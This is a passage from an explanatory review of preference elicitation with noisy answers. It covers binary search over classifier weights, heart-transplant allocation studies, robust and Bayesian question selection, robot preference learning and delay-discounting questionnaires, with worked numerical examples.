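The searches so far adjusted a sum of money. The preference parameter is often a weight instead, such as how much a doctor cares about catching cancers relative to avoiding false alarms. Binary search can find a weight too, but it reaches near ties sooner because utility is nearly flat around its peak.

### Binary search over an angle

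Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, call this problem metric elicitation. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two groups, for example patients with and without cancer. Let TP (true positives) be the share of all patients who have cancer and whom the classifier flags, and TN (true negatives) the share who are healthy and whom it clears. The doctor's utility is

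m<sub>1</sub>TP + m<sub>2</sub>TN.

Only the ratio of the weights affects the doctor's choices, so the researchers write the weights as cos θ and sin θ. At θ = 0° the doctor cares only about catching cancers, at 90° only about clearing healthy patients, and at 45° about both equally.

Each angle has its own best classifier. Suppose a statistical model gives each patient a probability p of having cancer. Flagging the patient is worth m<sub>1</sub>p on average and clearing them is worth m<sub>2</sub>(1 − p), so the doctor should flag everyone whose p is at least m<sub>2</sub>/(m<sub>1</sub> + m<sub>2</sub>). If m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2, this threshold is 20%. The utility of the matching classifier falls as the angle moves away from the doctor's own in either direction, so the algorithm has to find a single peak.

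The algorithm splits the range from 0° to 90° into four equal parts, which gives five angles, counting the two ends. It builds the best classifier for each angle and asks the doctor to compare each neighbouring pair, which takes four questions. The peak must be close to the angle whose classifier the doctor likes best, so the algorithm keeps the half of the range around that angle and repeats the process. If the answers contradict each other, it moves in a default direction. It stops when the range is no wider than a tolerance, ε. Narrowing 90° to 0.05 radians, or about 3°, takes five rounds and 20 questions. The number of questions grows with log(1/ε), and the researchers prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

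### How quickly the gaps shrink

A simple case shows what happens to the utility gaps. Suppose the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the doctor's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so their best threshold is 0.2. Moving the threshold to t changes the decision for every patient between 0.2 and t. Each of those decisions costs the distance between the patient's probability and 0.2. The total loss per patient in the population is therefore

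(t − 0.2)²/2.

So the gap between two thresholds equals the distance between them times the distance from their midpoint to 0.2. Both distances shrink as the search narrows. The table shows the search when the person answering never errs. For simplicity, the search is over thresholds instead of angles, and the gaps are in points per 1,000 patients, where catching a cancer is worth 0.8 points and clearing a healthy patient is worth 0.2.

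| Round | Range of thresholds | Smallest gap among the four questions | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 19 | 169 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.6 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.156 to 0.219 | 0.07 | 0.6 |

Halving the range here cuts the gaps to roughly a quarter, whereas halving the distance to the indifference point in the search over sums of money only halved the gap.

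### The guarantee and its square root

Hiranandani and colleagues assume unrestricted threshold noise, writing ε<sub>Ω</sub> for the utility gap below which the doctor's answers can be wrong. They then prove that the error in either weight is at most

√2 ε + (2/k<sub>0</sub>)√(2k<sub>1</sub>ε<sub>Ω</sub>).

The constants k<sub>0</sub> and k<sub>1</sub> limit how many patients have probabilities near the best threshold. The share within a short distance ν of it, on either side, must be between k<sub>0</sub>ν and k<sub>1</sub>ν. In the example, both constants are 1.

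The square root comes from the flat peak. If a threshold t loses (t − 0.2)²/2 compared with the best threshold, 0.2, a classifier within ε<sub>Ω</sub> of the best can have a threshold up to √(2ε<sub>Ω</sub>) away from 0.2. When ε<sub>Ω</sub> is 0.002, or two points per 1,000 patients, every threshold from 0.137 to 0.263 is that close to the best. Reducing the error tenfold would require a person who can detect gaps a hundred times smaller. For less evenly spread patients, the proof shows that the loss is at least k<sub>0</sub>²/(4k<sub>1</sub>) times the squared distance from the best threshold, which gives the constants in the formula.

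More rounds reduce only the first term. With ε = 0.05 and ε<sub>Ω</sub> = 0.002, the two terms are 0.07 and 0.13. Five more rounds cut the first to 0.002 and leave the second unchanged. From the fourth round of the example onwards, every gap is below two points, so every answer may be wrong. With this kind of noise, repeating the questions doesn't help either.

The constants in the guarantee are slightly optimistic. The proof assumes that the search ends at a classifier within ε<sub>Ω</sub> of the best, but a run of wrong answers can carry it further, because two classifiers can differ by less than ε<sub>Ω</sub> even when both are more than ε<sub>Ω</sub> below the best. In the example, wrong answers from the third round onwards could take the search to a threshold of 0.28, which scores 3.3 points below the best. The square root in the guarantee still holds.

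Comparing thresholds that are far apart could avoid the square root. Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.45 have a midpoint of 0.25, and the gap between them is 20 points, ten times what the doctor needs to answer reliably. A doctor who prefers the lower one must have a best threshold below 0.25. The answer can be wrong only if the midpoint is within 0.005 of the doctor's best threshold. The algorithm compares neighbours because the researchers also wanted it to work for utility functions that are not weighted sums, where comparing two distant classifiers gives less information about the peak.

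Widely spaced pairs help people if errors depend only on the utility gap. But by Shubatt and Yang's account, difficulty depends on the ratio of gap to distance. That ratio is 0.14 both for thresholds of 0.05 and 0.45 and for thresholds of 0.24 and 0.26, so the wide pair would be no easier.

Small datasets cause a further problem, even when every answer is correct. Hiranandani and colleagues simulated error-free answers for 28 sets of weights. The search missed the true angle by more than 0.05 radians in 14% of cases with a dataset of 19,020 records, and in 43% with a dataset of 569. With few records, neighbouring angles can produce classifiers with identical results, and the search gets stuck on an exact tie.

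### A trial with ten people

Hiranandani's later thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), tested the method on ten people with some experience in machine learning or biomedical research. The participants compared breast cancer classifiers using charts that showed the results per 100 patients. Hiranandani smoothed the results from the dataset's 699 records to avoid identical pairs. The search stopped at 0.05 radians and needed at most three questions per round, since the third answer settles which half to keep.

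Every participant put more weight on catching cancers, ranging from 0.64 to 0.97 when the two weights were scaled to add up to 1. Each participant then answered 15 more questions about random pairs. Their fitted weights predicted 91% of these answers on average, with a range of 73% to 100%, and more than 85% for nine of the ten people.

Hiranandani points out that the study had no baseline for these figures, but we can estimate one from the design. The random pairs came from a circle on a plot of TP against TN. If they were spread evenly, one classifier had both higher TP and higher TN in about half of them, and anyone with positive weights would choose it. Weighting TP and TN equally would match the choices of an error-free person with weights of 0.875 and 0.125 about 80% of the time. The fitted weights probably did better, but each person answered 15 questions, so a single answer changes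 their score by almost seven percentage points.

Participants seemed to take longer late in the search, when the classifiers were close, although Hiranandani didn't time them. The thesis presents this as support for threshold noise, but the slowdown fits the drift-diffusion model, which has no such threshold, just as well.

In interviews afterwards, all ten said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with confidence how much worse.

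### When chance supplies the pairs

With more than two objectives, the elicitor has to find several weights at once. Suppose w lists the weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and x and y list two options' scores on each objective. The utility gap is w·(x − y), the weighted sum of the score differences.

Ge and colleagues study what an elicitor can learn when it can't choose the questions, for example when it is given a file of past choices. They first show that no method can learn efficiently from every possible source of pairs if the error probability approaches one half smoothly as the gap in value between two options closes, as it does with normal or logistic noise.

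In the proof, a source keeps supplying one pair of nearly identical options. If each answer has a 49% chance of being wrong, it takes about 6,800 answers for the majority to be 95% likely to be right. At 49.9%, it takes about 680,000. The options can be arbitrarily close. To show that an elicitor can't reliably get 95% of predictions right, Ge and colleagues use a pair whose error probability is within about two billionths of one half.

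This worst case is fairly harmless. The result counts every wrong prediction equally, however small the gap between the options, but if all the pairs are near ties, a wrong prediction leaves the person almost no worse off. Learning becomes efficient again if the pairs vary enough and few of them are very close. Specifically, the share of pairs with error probabilities within t of one half has to shrink at least as fast as some power of t.

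Estimating the weights is harder than predicting choices, and the main obstacle is which pairs people are asked to compare, not noise in their answers. Suppose that in every pair one option is better on every objective. A person who never errs will always choose it, whatever their weights, so no number of answers would show how they trade one objective against another.

A noise assumption can help the elicitor learn the weights. If the noise is logistic and its scale is known, the elicitor can infer the gap in value between two options from how often a person picks the worse one, and that gap depends on the weights. Ge and colleagues note that such a structured noise model adds information to each answer. But people rarely choose an option that is worse in every respect, so an elicitor who relied on these errors would be learning mostly from the assumed error curve.

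### Choosing the pairs

An elicitor who can choose the questions avoids both difficulties. Ge and colleagues use binary search to find one dimension of the weights at a time. Each question offers two options that a person would value equally if their weights were in the middle of the remaining range. The answer shows which side of the middle the true weights are on. Without noise, the number of questions needed to find m weights to accuracy ε is proportional to m log(√m/ε). Six weights at an accuracy of 0.05 take about 25 questions.

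When answers are noisy, their algorithm repeats each question many times. If one answer has a clear majority, it halves the range as before. If the split is close to even, it takes the middle as close to the true weights, records that value and moves on to the next dimension instead of collecting ever more answers to break the near tie.

The guarantee still requires far more answers than people could give. The number of repetitions grows with 1/(p<sub>0</sub> − 1/2)², where p<sub>0</sub> is the chance of a right answer at the smallest gap that matters, ε/√(m − 1). For six weights, an accuracy of 0.05, 95% confidence and logistic noise with a scale of 0.05, where utility runs from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 2,000 repetitions of each of the 25 questions. Fewer would probably be enough in practice, but the formula also assumes that people answer each repetition independently.

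### Cutting and sieving

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, wanted a method that people could finish. They asked what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve, with six objectives:

- years of life gained per donor heart
- survival on the waiting list
- the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year
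- transplant rates for socio-economically disadvantaged patients
- transplant rates for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance that hearts travel

Each question showed two sets of outcomes for the whole system, and participants could also answer "too close to call".

The method starts with every possible set of weights and rules some out after each answer. If the person prefers x to y, it keeps only the weights for which w·(x − y) is at least −δ. If the margin δ were 0, one wrong answer on a near tie would permanently exclude the true weights. The study with people used δ = 0.01, so a wrong answer doesn't exclude the true weights if they value x and y within 0.01 of each other.

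For the next question, the algorithm takes a central point among the remaining weights and constructs two options with equal utility at that point. The options differ in the direction where the weights are least certain. As the estimate improves, the questions therefore get closer to ties, as in binary search. The study set the two options 0.3 apart, so once the central point is within 0.05 of the true weights, the options' true utilities can't differ by more than 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015.

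A "too close to call" answer rules out more weights, because the algorithm keeps only those that put the gap between −δ and δ. This is risky when δ is 0.01. Duffy and Smith's participants sometimes gave the third reply about lines that clearly differed, and if someone gives it at a gap of 0.05, the algorithm will discard their true weights.

Cutting alone can stall, and nobody has proved a limit on how many questions it takes, so the algorithm switches to sieving if the remaining region is still too large after 30 questions. It covers the possible weights with a fine grid of millions of candidates, each scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. Each candidate also serves as a set of outcomes. A person's favourite among sets scaled this way is the one whose proportions match their weights, so finding it also finds the weights.

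In each round, the algorithm draws a small random sample of candidates and has the person sort them through pairwise questions. The sorted order implies inequalities on the weights. The algorithm then discards, without asking more questions, every candidate that couldn't beat the current favourite under any weights satisfying those inequalities. Without noise, this removes at least half of the remaining candidates in an average round.

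Sieving has the flat-peak problem again, because a candidate at distance r from the true weights loses only r²/2 in utility. A candidate 0.05 away loses 0.00125, an eighth of the margin, so the promised accuracy of 0.05 holds only for error-free answers. Zilberstein and colleagues also analyse answers that can be wrong by up to δ. Because these errors add up when the algorithm combines several inequalities, they cap the total weight it can put on the inequalities at 4. Even so, with δ = 0.01, the algorithm could discard a candidate that beats the favourite by 0.04. If that candidate were the true one, the favourite could be as far as √(2 × 0.04) ≈ 0.28 from it.

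### Simulated noise

Zilberstein and colleagues compared their hybrid of cutting and sieving with several other methods, including attribute-wise binary search, their name for the algorithm by Ge and colleagues. When the simulated people made no errors, the hybrid and attribute-wise binary search needed about the same number of questions. Cutting alone took up to about 50 questions, sieving alone took more than 100 at high accuracy, and random questions failed to reach the target within 250.

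The researchers then added a random term, drawn uniformly between −δ and δ, to each utility gap and ran 20 simulated people at each noise level. Attribute-wise binary search degraded most, and the hybrid's error was 30% lower. At the highest noise level, δ = 0.1, the errors of the hybrid and of cutting alone stayed below 0.35. That is still large, since the average weights in the study with people are about 0.60 from equal weights on the same scale. A method with an error of 0.35 would estimate someone's priorities only roughly.

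Attribute-wise binary search probably did badly because, like ordinary binary search, it never returns to what it has ruled out. Its reported number of questions matches the version for error-free answers, which asks each question once. A fairer comparison would also include the version with repeated questions, limited to the same total number of answers. The simulated noise also favours methods with a margin, because it never produces an error at a gap above δ. Adding a few random errors on easy questions would test the hybrid more severely.

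### Twenty-six people

The study's participants came from academic communities. Twenty-six people finished, answering 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74), and 22 dropped out after an average of 8.3. Those who finished gave the most weight to years of life gained (0.37 on average) and survival on the waiting list (0.28), and the least to the distance that hearts travel (0.04).

Each person then answered ten random validation questions. The table shows how often the answers matched that person's fitted weights. A choice counts as a match if the fitted weights favour the chosen option, or favour the other one by no more than the margin.

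| Margin | All answers | Excluding "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

Widening the margin can only raise agreement, because every question inside it counts as a match whichever option the person chooses. Zilberstein and colleagues describe the agreement at a margin of 0.1 as nearly perfect. If the validation questions were spread evenly over the possible outcomes, a rough calculation suggests that about half had a fitted gap below 0.1. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would then score about 75% at that margin, compared with 50% at a margin of zero. The 80% agreement for definite choices at a margin of zero is therefore more informative. The lower figure of 75.8% includes 12 "too close to call" answers, which almost never count as matches at a margin of zero because the fitted weights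 hardly ever produce an exact tie.

The algorithm assumes that no answer is wrong by more than 0.01. In the table, about 18% of definite answers contradicted the fitted weights by more than that, and about 6% by more than 0.1.

Not all of these contradictions are human errors. The gap in the table is calculated from the fitted weights, so it is wrong whenever the weights are wrong. Disagreement at a large fitted gap could be a slip, a badly estimated weight, or a preference that no set of weights can express, such as refusing any plan in which survival falls below 60%. Asking some validation questions twice would help distinguish slips from the other two. If people gave the same answer both times and the fitted weights still predicted the other answer, the error would more likely be in the model.

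The researchers also checked whether the fitted weights were missing structure by having three language models predict the validation answers of thirteen participants who had explained some of their answers in writing. The models were given those explanations and the participants' earlier choices. The fitted weights predicted 82.3% of the answers correctly, and the best language model setup predicted 79.2%. This is mild evidence that the weights weren't missing an obvious pattern, but the difference is only about four answers out of 130.

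Errors in the weights may matter less for the final decision. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and used them to design an allocation policy. In a simulation with real patient records from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Utility was calculated assuming the elicited weights were correct, so these scores don't test the elicitation. But a simple policy that always gave the heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life scored 92%, so most of the improvement over current policy required knowing only that people care a lot about years of life.

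### Recommendations that allow for bounded errors

To recommend one option from a known list, the elicitor doesn't need precise weights. Suppose three housing policies score (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) on efficiency and fairness. The second is best for anyone whose weight on efficiency is between 0.43 and 0.6. Once the answers place the weight between 0.45 and 0.58, further questions can't change the recommendation. If they place it between 0.55 and 0.65, either the first or second policy could be best, but the weighted score of either is at most 0.025 below that of the best policy.

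Vayanos, Ye and colleagues build their method on this idea in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020). They worked with the agency that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, whose staff could choose between two policies but found it very hard to describe their preferences fully. The method chooses the questions and the final recommendation together for the best worst-case result, measured either by the utility of the recommended option or by its regret, which is how much worse it is than the best option available.

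The model by Vayanos and colleagues requires only that the errors, taken together, lie within a bounded set defined by linear inequalities. It assigns no probabilities to errors. Such a set could cap the total error over ten answers at 0.05. One answer could then be wrong by 0.05, or five by 0.01 each, but not all ten by 0.05. A separate margin of 0.05 for each answer would allow all ten to be wrong by that much and leave many more weights possible. An earlier method by Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair limits how many answers can be inconsistent. Vayanos and colleagues argue that their set is more realistic because it rules out unlikely errors.

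In their simulations, the method gave better worst-case recommendations than existing methods. Finding the best questions is computationally hard in general, and the exact formulation grows exponentially with the number of questions, though the researchers aim for surveys of only about ten. The worst-case guarantee depends on the error set being large enough. If someone misreads one easy question, their error can fall far outside the set, and the method may then rule out their true weights with no warning. A larger set would protect against such mistakes but make every answer less informative.

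## Choosing informative questions when answers are noisy

Binary search, probabilistic bisection and the searches over weights all lead to questions about near ties, where people answer least reliably. These questions are still worth asking if the person's answers change quickly as the offer moves past their indifference point.

### Why an unreliable answer can be informative

People answer an offer of 95 pounds today reliably, but the elicitor learns little from their answers. Suppose the elicitor instead offers 70 pounds to the person in the running example 25 times and counts how often they accept. The expected share is 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With logistic noise and s = 2.5 pounds, the chance of acceptance rises by 10 points per pound at the tie, so a 10-point error in the share shifts the estimate of the tie by one pound. With 25 offers of 75 pounds, the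 expected share is 88%, with a standard deviation of only 6.5 points. But the chance of acceptance rises by only 4.2 points per pound there, so a 6.5-point error shifts the estimate by 1.54 pounds.

Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for a yes-or-no answer is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the answer. If p is the chance that the person takes the money, the logistic curve has slope p(1 − p)/s and the answer has variance p(1 − p), so one answer carries information

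p(1 − p)/s²

about the indifference point. The standard error of a good estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. Each answer at the tie carries 1/(4s²), or 0.04, so 25 answers give a standard error of one pound.

The figure of 25 answers is far below the worst case of about 230, which allows for almost random answers at every offer. But it assumes that the elicitor knows the error curve and has already found the right region, and even then the estimate is off by more than a pound about a third of the time.

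The offers don't have to be exactly at the tie. Reaching the same precision takes 32 answers when the offers are 2.50 pounds from the tie and 60 when they are 5 pounds away. At 20 pounds, where the person almost never errs, it takes about 18,600.

### How the best question depends on the error curve

Several error curves look alike near a tie but imply different best questions. The table shows how many answers are needed for a standard error of one pound, using the parameters from the earlier comparison of models. In the last row, the noise scale is 12.5/g pounds at a gap of g pounds, so it grows from 2.5 pounds at a gap of 5 pounds to 10 pounds at a gap of 1.25 pounds.

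| Error curve | At the tie | Gap of 2.5 | Gap of 4 | Gap of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic noise | 25 | 32 | 45 | 138 |
| Normal noise | 25 | 29 | 36 | 100 |
| Logistic noise with 2% lapses | 27 | 35 | 52 | 203 |
| Threshold, uniform | 25 | 19 | 9 | no information |
| Noise scale grows near the tie | no information | 27 | 14 | 64 |

With uniform threshold noise, the tie is the least informative question inside the bound. If the noise scale grows near the tie, as in the last row, the most informative offer is about 4.40 pounds from the indifference point. People's answers might get noisier near the tie if they put less effort into questions that seem close.

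A different kind of threshold noise makes questions near a tie uninformative. Suppose a person answers at random whenever an offer is within 5 pounds of their indifference point and always answers correctly otherwise. If they accept 70 pounds half the time, their indifference point could be anywhere between 65 and 75, and repeating the offer can't narrow that range.

The informative offers are then at the edges of the range. If the person refuses 74.90 pounds, their indifference point can't be below 69.90, because they would have accepted. If they accept 65.10 pounds, it can't be above 70.10. The person gives each of these answers only half the time, but together the two answers locate the indifference point to within 20 pence. Real people are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, so an elicitor shouldn't count on this precision.

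Offers at the indifference point also give no information about the noise scale s, because the answers split evenly whatever s is. With logistic noise, the best offers for estimating s are 2.4s from the indifference point, or 6 pounds in the example, where the person errs 8% of the time. To estimate both the indifference point and s, a good compromise is to divide the questions between offers about 3.90 pounds above and below that point.

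If the elicitor can also vary the delay, some ties are more informative than others. With exponential discounting and a noise scale of 2.5 pounds at every delay, the best delay for estimating a discount rate k is 1/k, which is 2.8 years for this person. At that delay, they value 100 pounds at about 37 pounds today. One answer at that tie gives as much information about k as 2.2 answers at the one-year tie.

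### Utility balance in survey design

Researchers who design choice surveys have argued about near ties for decades. In 1996, Joel Huber and Klaus Zwerina recommended using prior estimates of people's preferences to make the options in each question similarly attractive, a property called utility balance. In 2008, Jordan Louviere and colleagues reported that people answered statistically efficient questions less consistently.

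These positions are compatible. Calculations of statistical efficiency usually assume the same noise scale for every question. Under that assumption, closer options produce less consistent but more informative answers. Inconsistency is a reason to avoid utility balance only if balanced questions also raise the noise scale by a fairly large amount. With logistic noise, a tie carries 2.4 times as much information as a question with a 12% error rate, so the noise scale would have to be about 54% higher on ties to cancel the advantage.

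Kingsley cites work on complex sets of options, including a study in which J. R. DeShazo and German Fermo varied the number of options and attributes and the correlation between attributes. In another, Joffre Swait and Wiktor Adamowicz found that choices were more random when questions were either very difficult or very easy. Neither study shows that balance itself raises the noise scale by half, but both suggest that a designer shouldn't assume the scale is constant.

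When options have several attributes, a useful question offers a choice between options that are about equally good but differ substantially, such as a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. If the options were identical, the answer would give no information about how the person weighs the attributes. But trade-offs between very different options may also be harder to judge.

### Expected information gain

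Fisher information describes the best question for someone whose indifference point is already roughly known. A Bayesian elicitor can choose questions from the start by calculating the expected information gain of each one:

1. Assign a probability to every possible value of the preference parameter.
2. For each candidate question, use the error curve to predict how likely each answer is.
3. Use Bayes' rule to work out how the probabilities would change after each answer.
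4. Calculate how much each answer would reduce the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and average over the answers.
5. Ask the question with the largest average reduction, update the probabilities and start again.

Suppose earlier answers have left two equally likely indifference points, 60 and 80 pounds, and the noise is logistic with s = 2.5. If the elicitor offers 70 pounds, someone at 60 takes it 98% of the time and someone at 80 refuses it 98% of the time. Whatever the answer, one possibility rises from 50% to 98%, and the expected information gain is 0.87 bits. If the elicitor offers 80 pounds, someone at 60 almost always takes it but someone at 80 chooses at random, so the expected gain is only 0.31 bits.

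The same gain can be written as the elicitor's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the elicitor knew the person's preferences, averaged over the possible preferences. The best question is therefore one whose answer is hard for the elicitor to predict but easy for the person to give.

These calculations can be slow when there are many parameters. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) speeds them up with a particle filter, which replaces the full probability distribution with a sample of weighted candidate values.

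In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method without probabilities. For each set of weights, they count how many mistakes the person must have made if those weights are the true ones. They keep the sets that imply the fewest mistakes, or nearly the fewest, and ask more questions until the same option is best under all of them.

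Some methods assume that every answer has the same chance ρ of being wrong, and judge a set of weights by how many answers it implies are mistakes. If a wrong set of weights disagrees with the true one on K questions, it implies K(1 − 2ρ) more mistakes on average than the true weights do, with a standard deviation of 2√(Kρ(1 − ρ)). For ten questions and ρ = 0.1, that is eight more mistakes with a standard deviation of 1.9, so the wrong weights are easy to reject. But weights close to the true ones disagree with them only on near ties. If ρ is 0.4 on ten such questions, the difference is two mistakes with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the wrong weights are hard to reject. Counting mistakes also treats a mistake on a near tie as equal to one on an easy question, although a mistake on a near tie is much weaker evidence against a set of weights.

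### Volume removal and identical options

Robots that learn people's preferences have often chosen questions by a different rule, called volume removal. After each answer, the robot multiplies the probability of every possible set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would give that answer. The total then falls below one, and the rule picks the question with the largest expected fall. If the robot predicts the two answers with probabilities m and 1 − m, the expected fall is

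1 − m² − (1 − m)²,

which is greatest when m is one half.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a question with two identical options reaches this maximum. Either answer halves the probability of every set of weights, so scaling the total back to one restores the original distribution and the robot learns nothing. The table compares the two rules in the example with possible indifference points of 60 and 80 pounds.

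| Question | Elicitor's uncertainty about the answer | Remaining uncertainty if preferences were known | Information gain in bits | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 pounds today or 100 in a year | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 80 pounds today or 100 in a year | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 70 pounds today or 70 pounds today | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Volume removal has still worked reasonably well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the optimisation often settles on a locally optimal question, which may be more informative than the pair of identical options.

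Simulations compared two rules for choosing questions, information gain and volume removal, in four tasks with 100 random sets of weights. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on. Adding an "about equal" reply helped volume removal, but information gain was still faster.

They also tested both rules with people, 15 in simulations of driving and of tossing objects into baskets, and 12 with a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks, and volume removal gave them several pairs they couldn't tell apart. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned through information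 gain. The samples were small, but the comparison is fairly convincing because each person answered questions from both rules.

Choosing questions one at a time by information gain can be worse than planning the whole sequence. Bıyık and colleagues prove a limit on the loss when the questions come from a fixed list. With about three times as many questions, choosing one at a time obtains at least 95% of the information in the best sequence.

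### Easy questions run out

Choosing questions by expected information gain soon leads to near ties. In the running example, if the indifference point could be anywhere from 0 to 100 pounds, the first offer of 50 pounds has an expected gain of 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit without noise. Most people would find that question easy. Once the range narrows to 67.50 to 72.50 pounds, every possible indifference point is close to the best offer of 70 pounds, and the expected gain falls to 0.06 bits. Halving the uncertainty again would take at least 18 more questions.

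The elicitor can therefore use expected gain to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the elicitor would stop before the range narrowed to 5 pounds. The rule doesn't specify how to set the penalty or account for whether further answers could change the final recommendation.

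### Building a question from scratch

Most software searches a list of possible questions for the best one. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) instead constructs the best pair of options to compare directly. It assumes that a person has an ideal point, such as a favourite shade of blue, and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

The method centres each pair of options on the current estimate of the ideal point, so that both answers are equally likely. The two options differ in the direction where the estimate is most uncertain. Finally, the method chooses how far apart to put them.

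With a constant noise scale, pairs of options that are farther apart always look better because the utility gap grows with distance. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people also struggle to compare options with little in common. In their model, an option's disutility is its squared distance from the ideal point, and the noise in judging each option is proportional to its disutility.

As a one-dimensional example of this effect, suppose the person's ideal point is one unit from the midpoint between the two options. The table shows the difference in disutility between the options, divided by the combined noise, in units where the person's general noise level is 1.

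| Distance of each option from the middle | Difference divided by noise |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.27 |

Options 0.1 units from the middle are too similar to compare reliably, and options 10 units away are both so far from the ideal that the person judges them inaccurately. The comparison is most reliable when each option is about as far from the middle as the ideal point is.

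The pairs should therefore move closer together as the estimate improves. But the model implies that people answer just as reliably when all these distances shrink by a factor of a thousand, because the noise shrinks with them. This seems implausible, since nobody can distinguish shades that differ by a thousandth of a visible step. Adding a minimum level of noise would make near ties difficult again.

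### When a harder type of question is worth the effort

An elicitor can also ask for the indifference point directly. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) combines pairwise choices with indifference adjustments, in which a person changes one attribute until two options are equally good. The software estimates each question type's expected information gain per unit of time and effort, and asks the type with the higher estimate. Burnat takes the time and effort figures from a study of 83 roofing professionals, for whom adjustments took about 15% more time and effort than choices.

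If a stated indifference point has the same logistic noise as a choice, with scale s, its Fisher information is 1/(3s²), only a third more than that of a choice at an exact tie. That gain would justify 15% more effort. But if the stated value's noise scale were 20% higher, it would provide 7% less information than the choice. Asking for the indifference point directly is more useful at the start, when the elicitor doesn't yet know where the tie is, because a stated value provides more than three times as much information as an equally noisy choice with a gap of 2s.

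Burnat tested the method on simulated people in design problems with several objectives. On the hardest problem, the recommended design fell short of the best one by 2.82 on average, compared with 3.77 to 3.90 for other approaches. This is weak evidence of an improvement because there were only five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Asking only for choices gave the same average results as asking only for adjustments on both of the harder problems, so the simulations provide little evidence about which type of question is better.

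A pairwise answer at a tie can be very informative about the proportions of the weights, which the elicitor needs to learn. The paper's statement that such an answer carries no information seems to contradict the result for logistic noise, but its formula measures information about the overall size of the weights relative to the noise. The overall size is already known because the weights add up to 1.

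### Five questions about delay

Researchers have used several short questionnaires to elicit real people's preferences. One of the shortest, published by Mikhail Koffarnus and Warren Bickel in 2014, measures how long a sum of money must be delayed before a person values it the same as half that sum today.

*Playing a video game is more than mere procrastination* used this task, starting with a choice between 50 dollars now and 100 dollars in three weeks. People who chose to wait saw a longer delay next, and people who took the money saw a shorter one. The delays lie on a logarithmic scale, and the first adjustment moves eight places along it. According to *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, five answers can lead to 32 results, from one hour to 25 years. A version with six questions has 64 possible results.

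With hyperbolic discounting at rate k, money loses half its value at a delay of 1/k, so the discount rate is one divided by the final delay. For the person in the running example, whose rate is 43% a year, money loses half its value after about 2.3 years.

This task is a binary search and treats every answer as correct. In the version in *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population*, the person in the example would face a delay of about two years after choosing to wait three weeks. For stakes of 100 pounds, they value the delayed money at about 54 pounds and the alternative at 50. With s = 2.5, they would already choose wrongly about 18% of the time on this second question. A wrong choice there would make the final delay less than two years and the estimated rate higher than 50%.

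An error of this size may not matter much when people's discount rates differ by factors of hundreds. The 32 results are also coarse, since each is about 50% longer than the one before if they are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale. The task can separate very patient people from very impatient ones, but it isn't suited to detecting small changes in one person.

### Adaptive design for delay discounting

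*Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) compared binary search with Bayesian question selection. Both methods asked people to choose between an immediate payment and 800 dollars later. The binary search used seven delays with six questions each. The Bayesian method could change both the delay and the immediate payment after every answer, and it chose the question expected to give the most information about the discount rate and the noise scale.

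In the first experiment, 58 students completed both methods twice on each of two visits about a month apart, with 42 questions each time. The researchers measured agreement between repeated estimates with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the two estimates are identical for every person.

Within a visit, agreement was 0.96 to 0.98 for the adaptive method and 0.90 to 0.95 for binary search. The adaptive method reached 0.9 after six or seven questions. Binary search needed 39 questions on the second visit and did not reach 0.9 on the first. Across the month, the adaptive method reached about 0.8 within ten questions, while binary search mostly stayed below 0.8. The adaptive method's drop from at least 0.96 within a visit to about 0.8 across visits suggests that something other than noise in individual answers changed over the month, such as people's circumstances or how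 they approached the task.

The adaptive method also did better with 35 patients being treated for addiction, reaching 0.9 after 11 questions compared with 27 for binary search. With 808 people online, it again took 11 questions.

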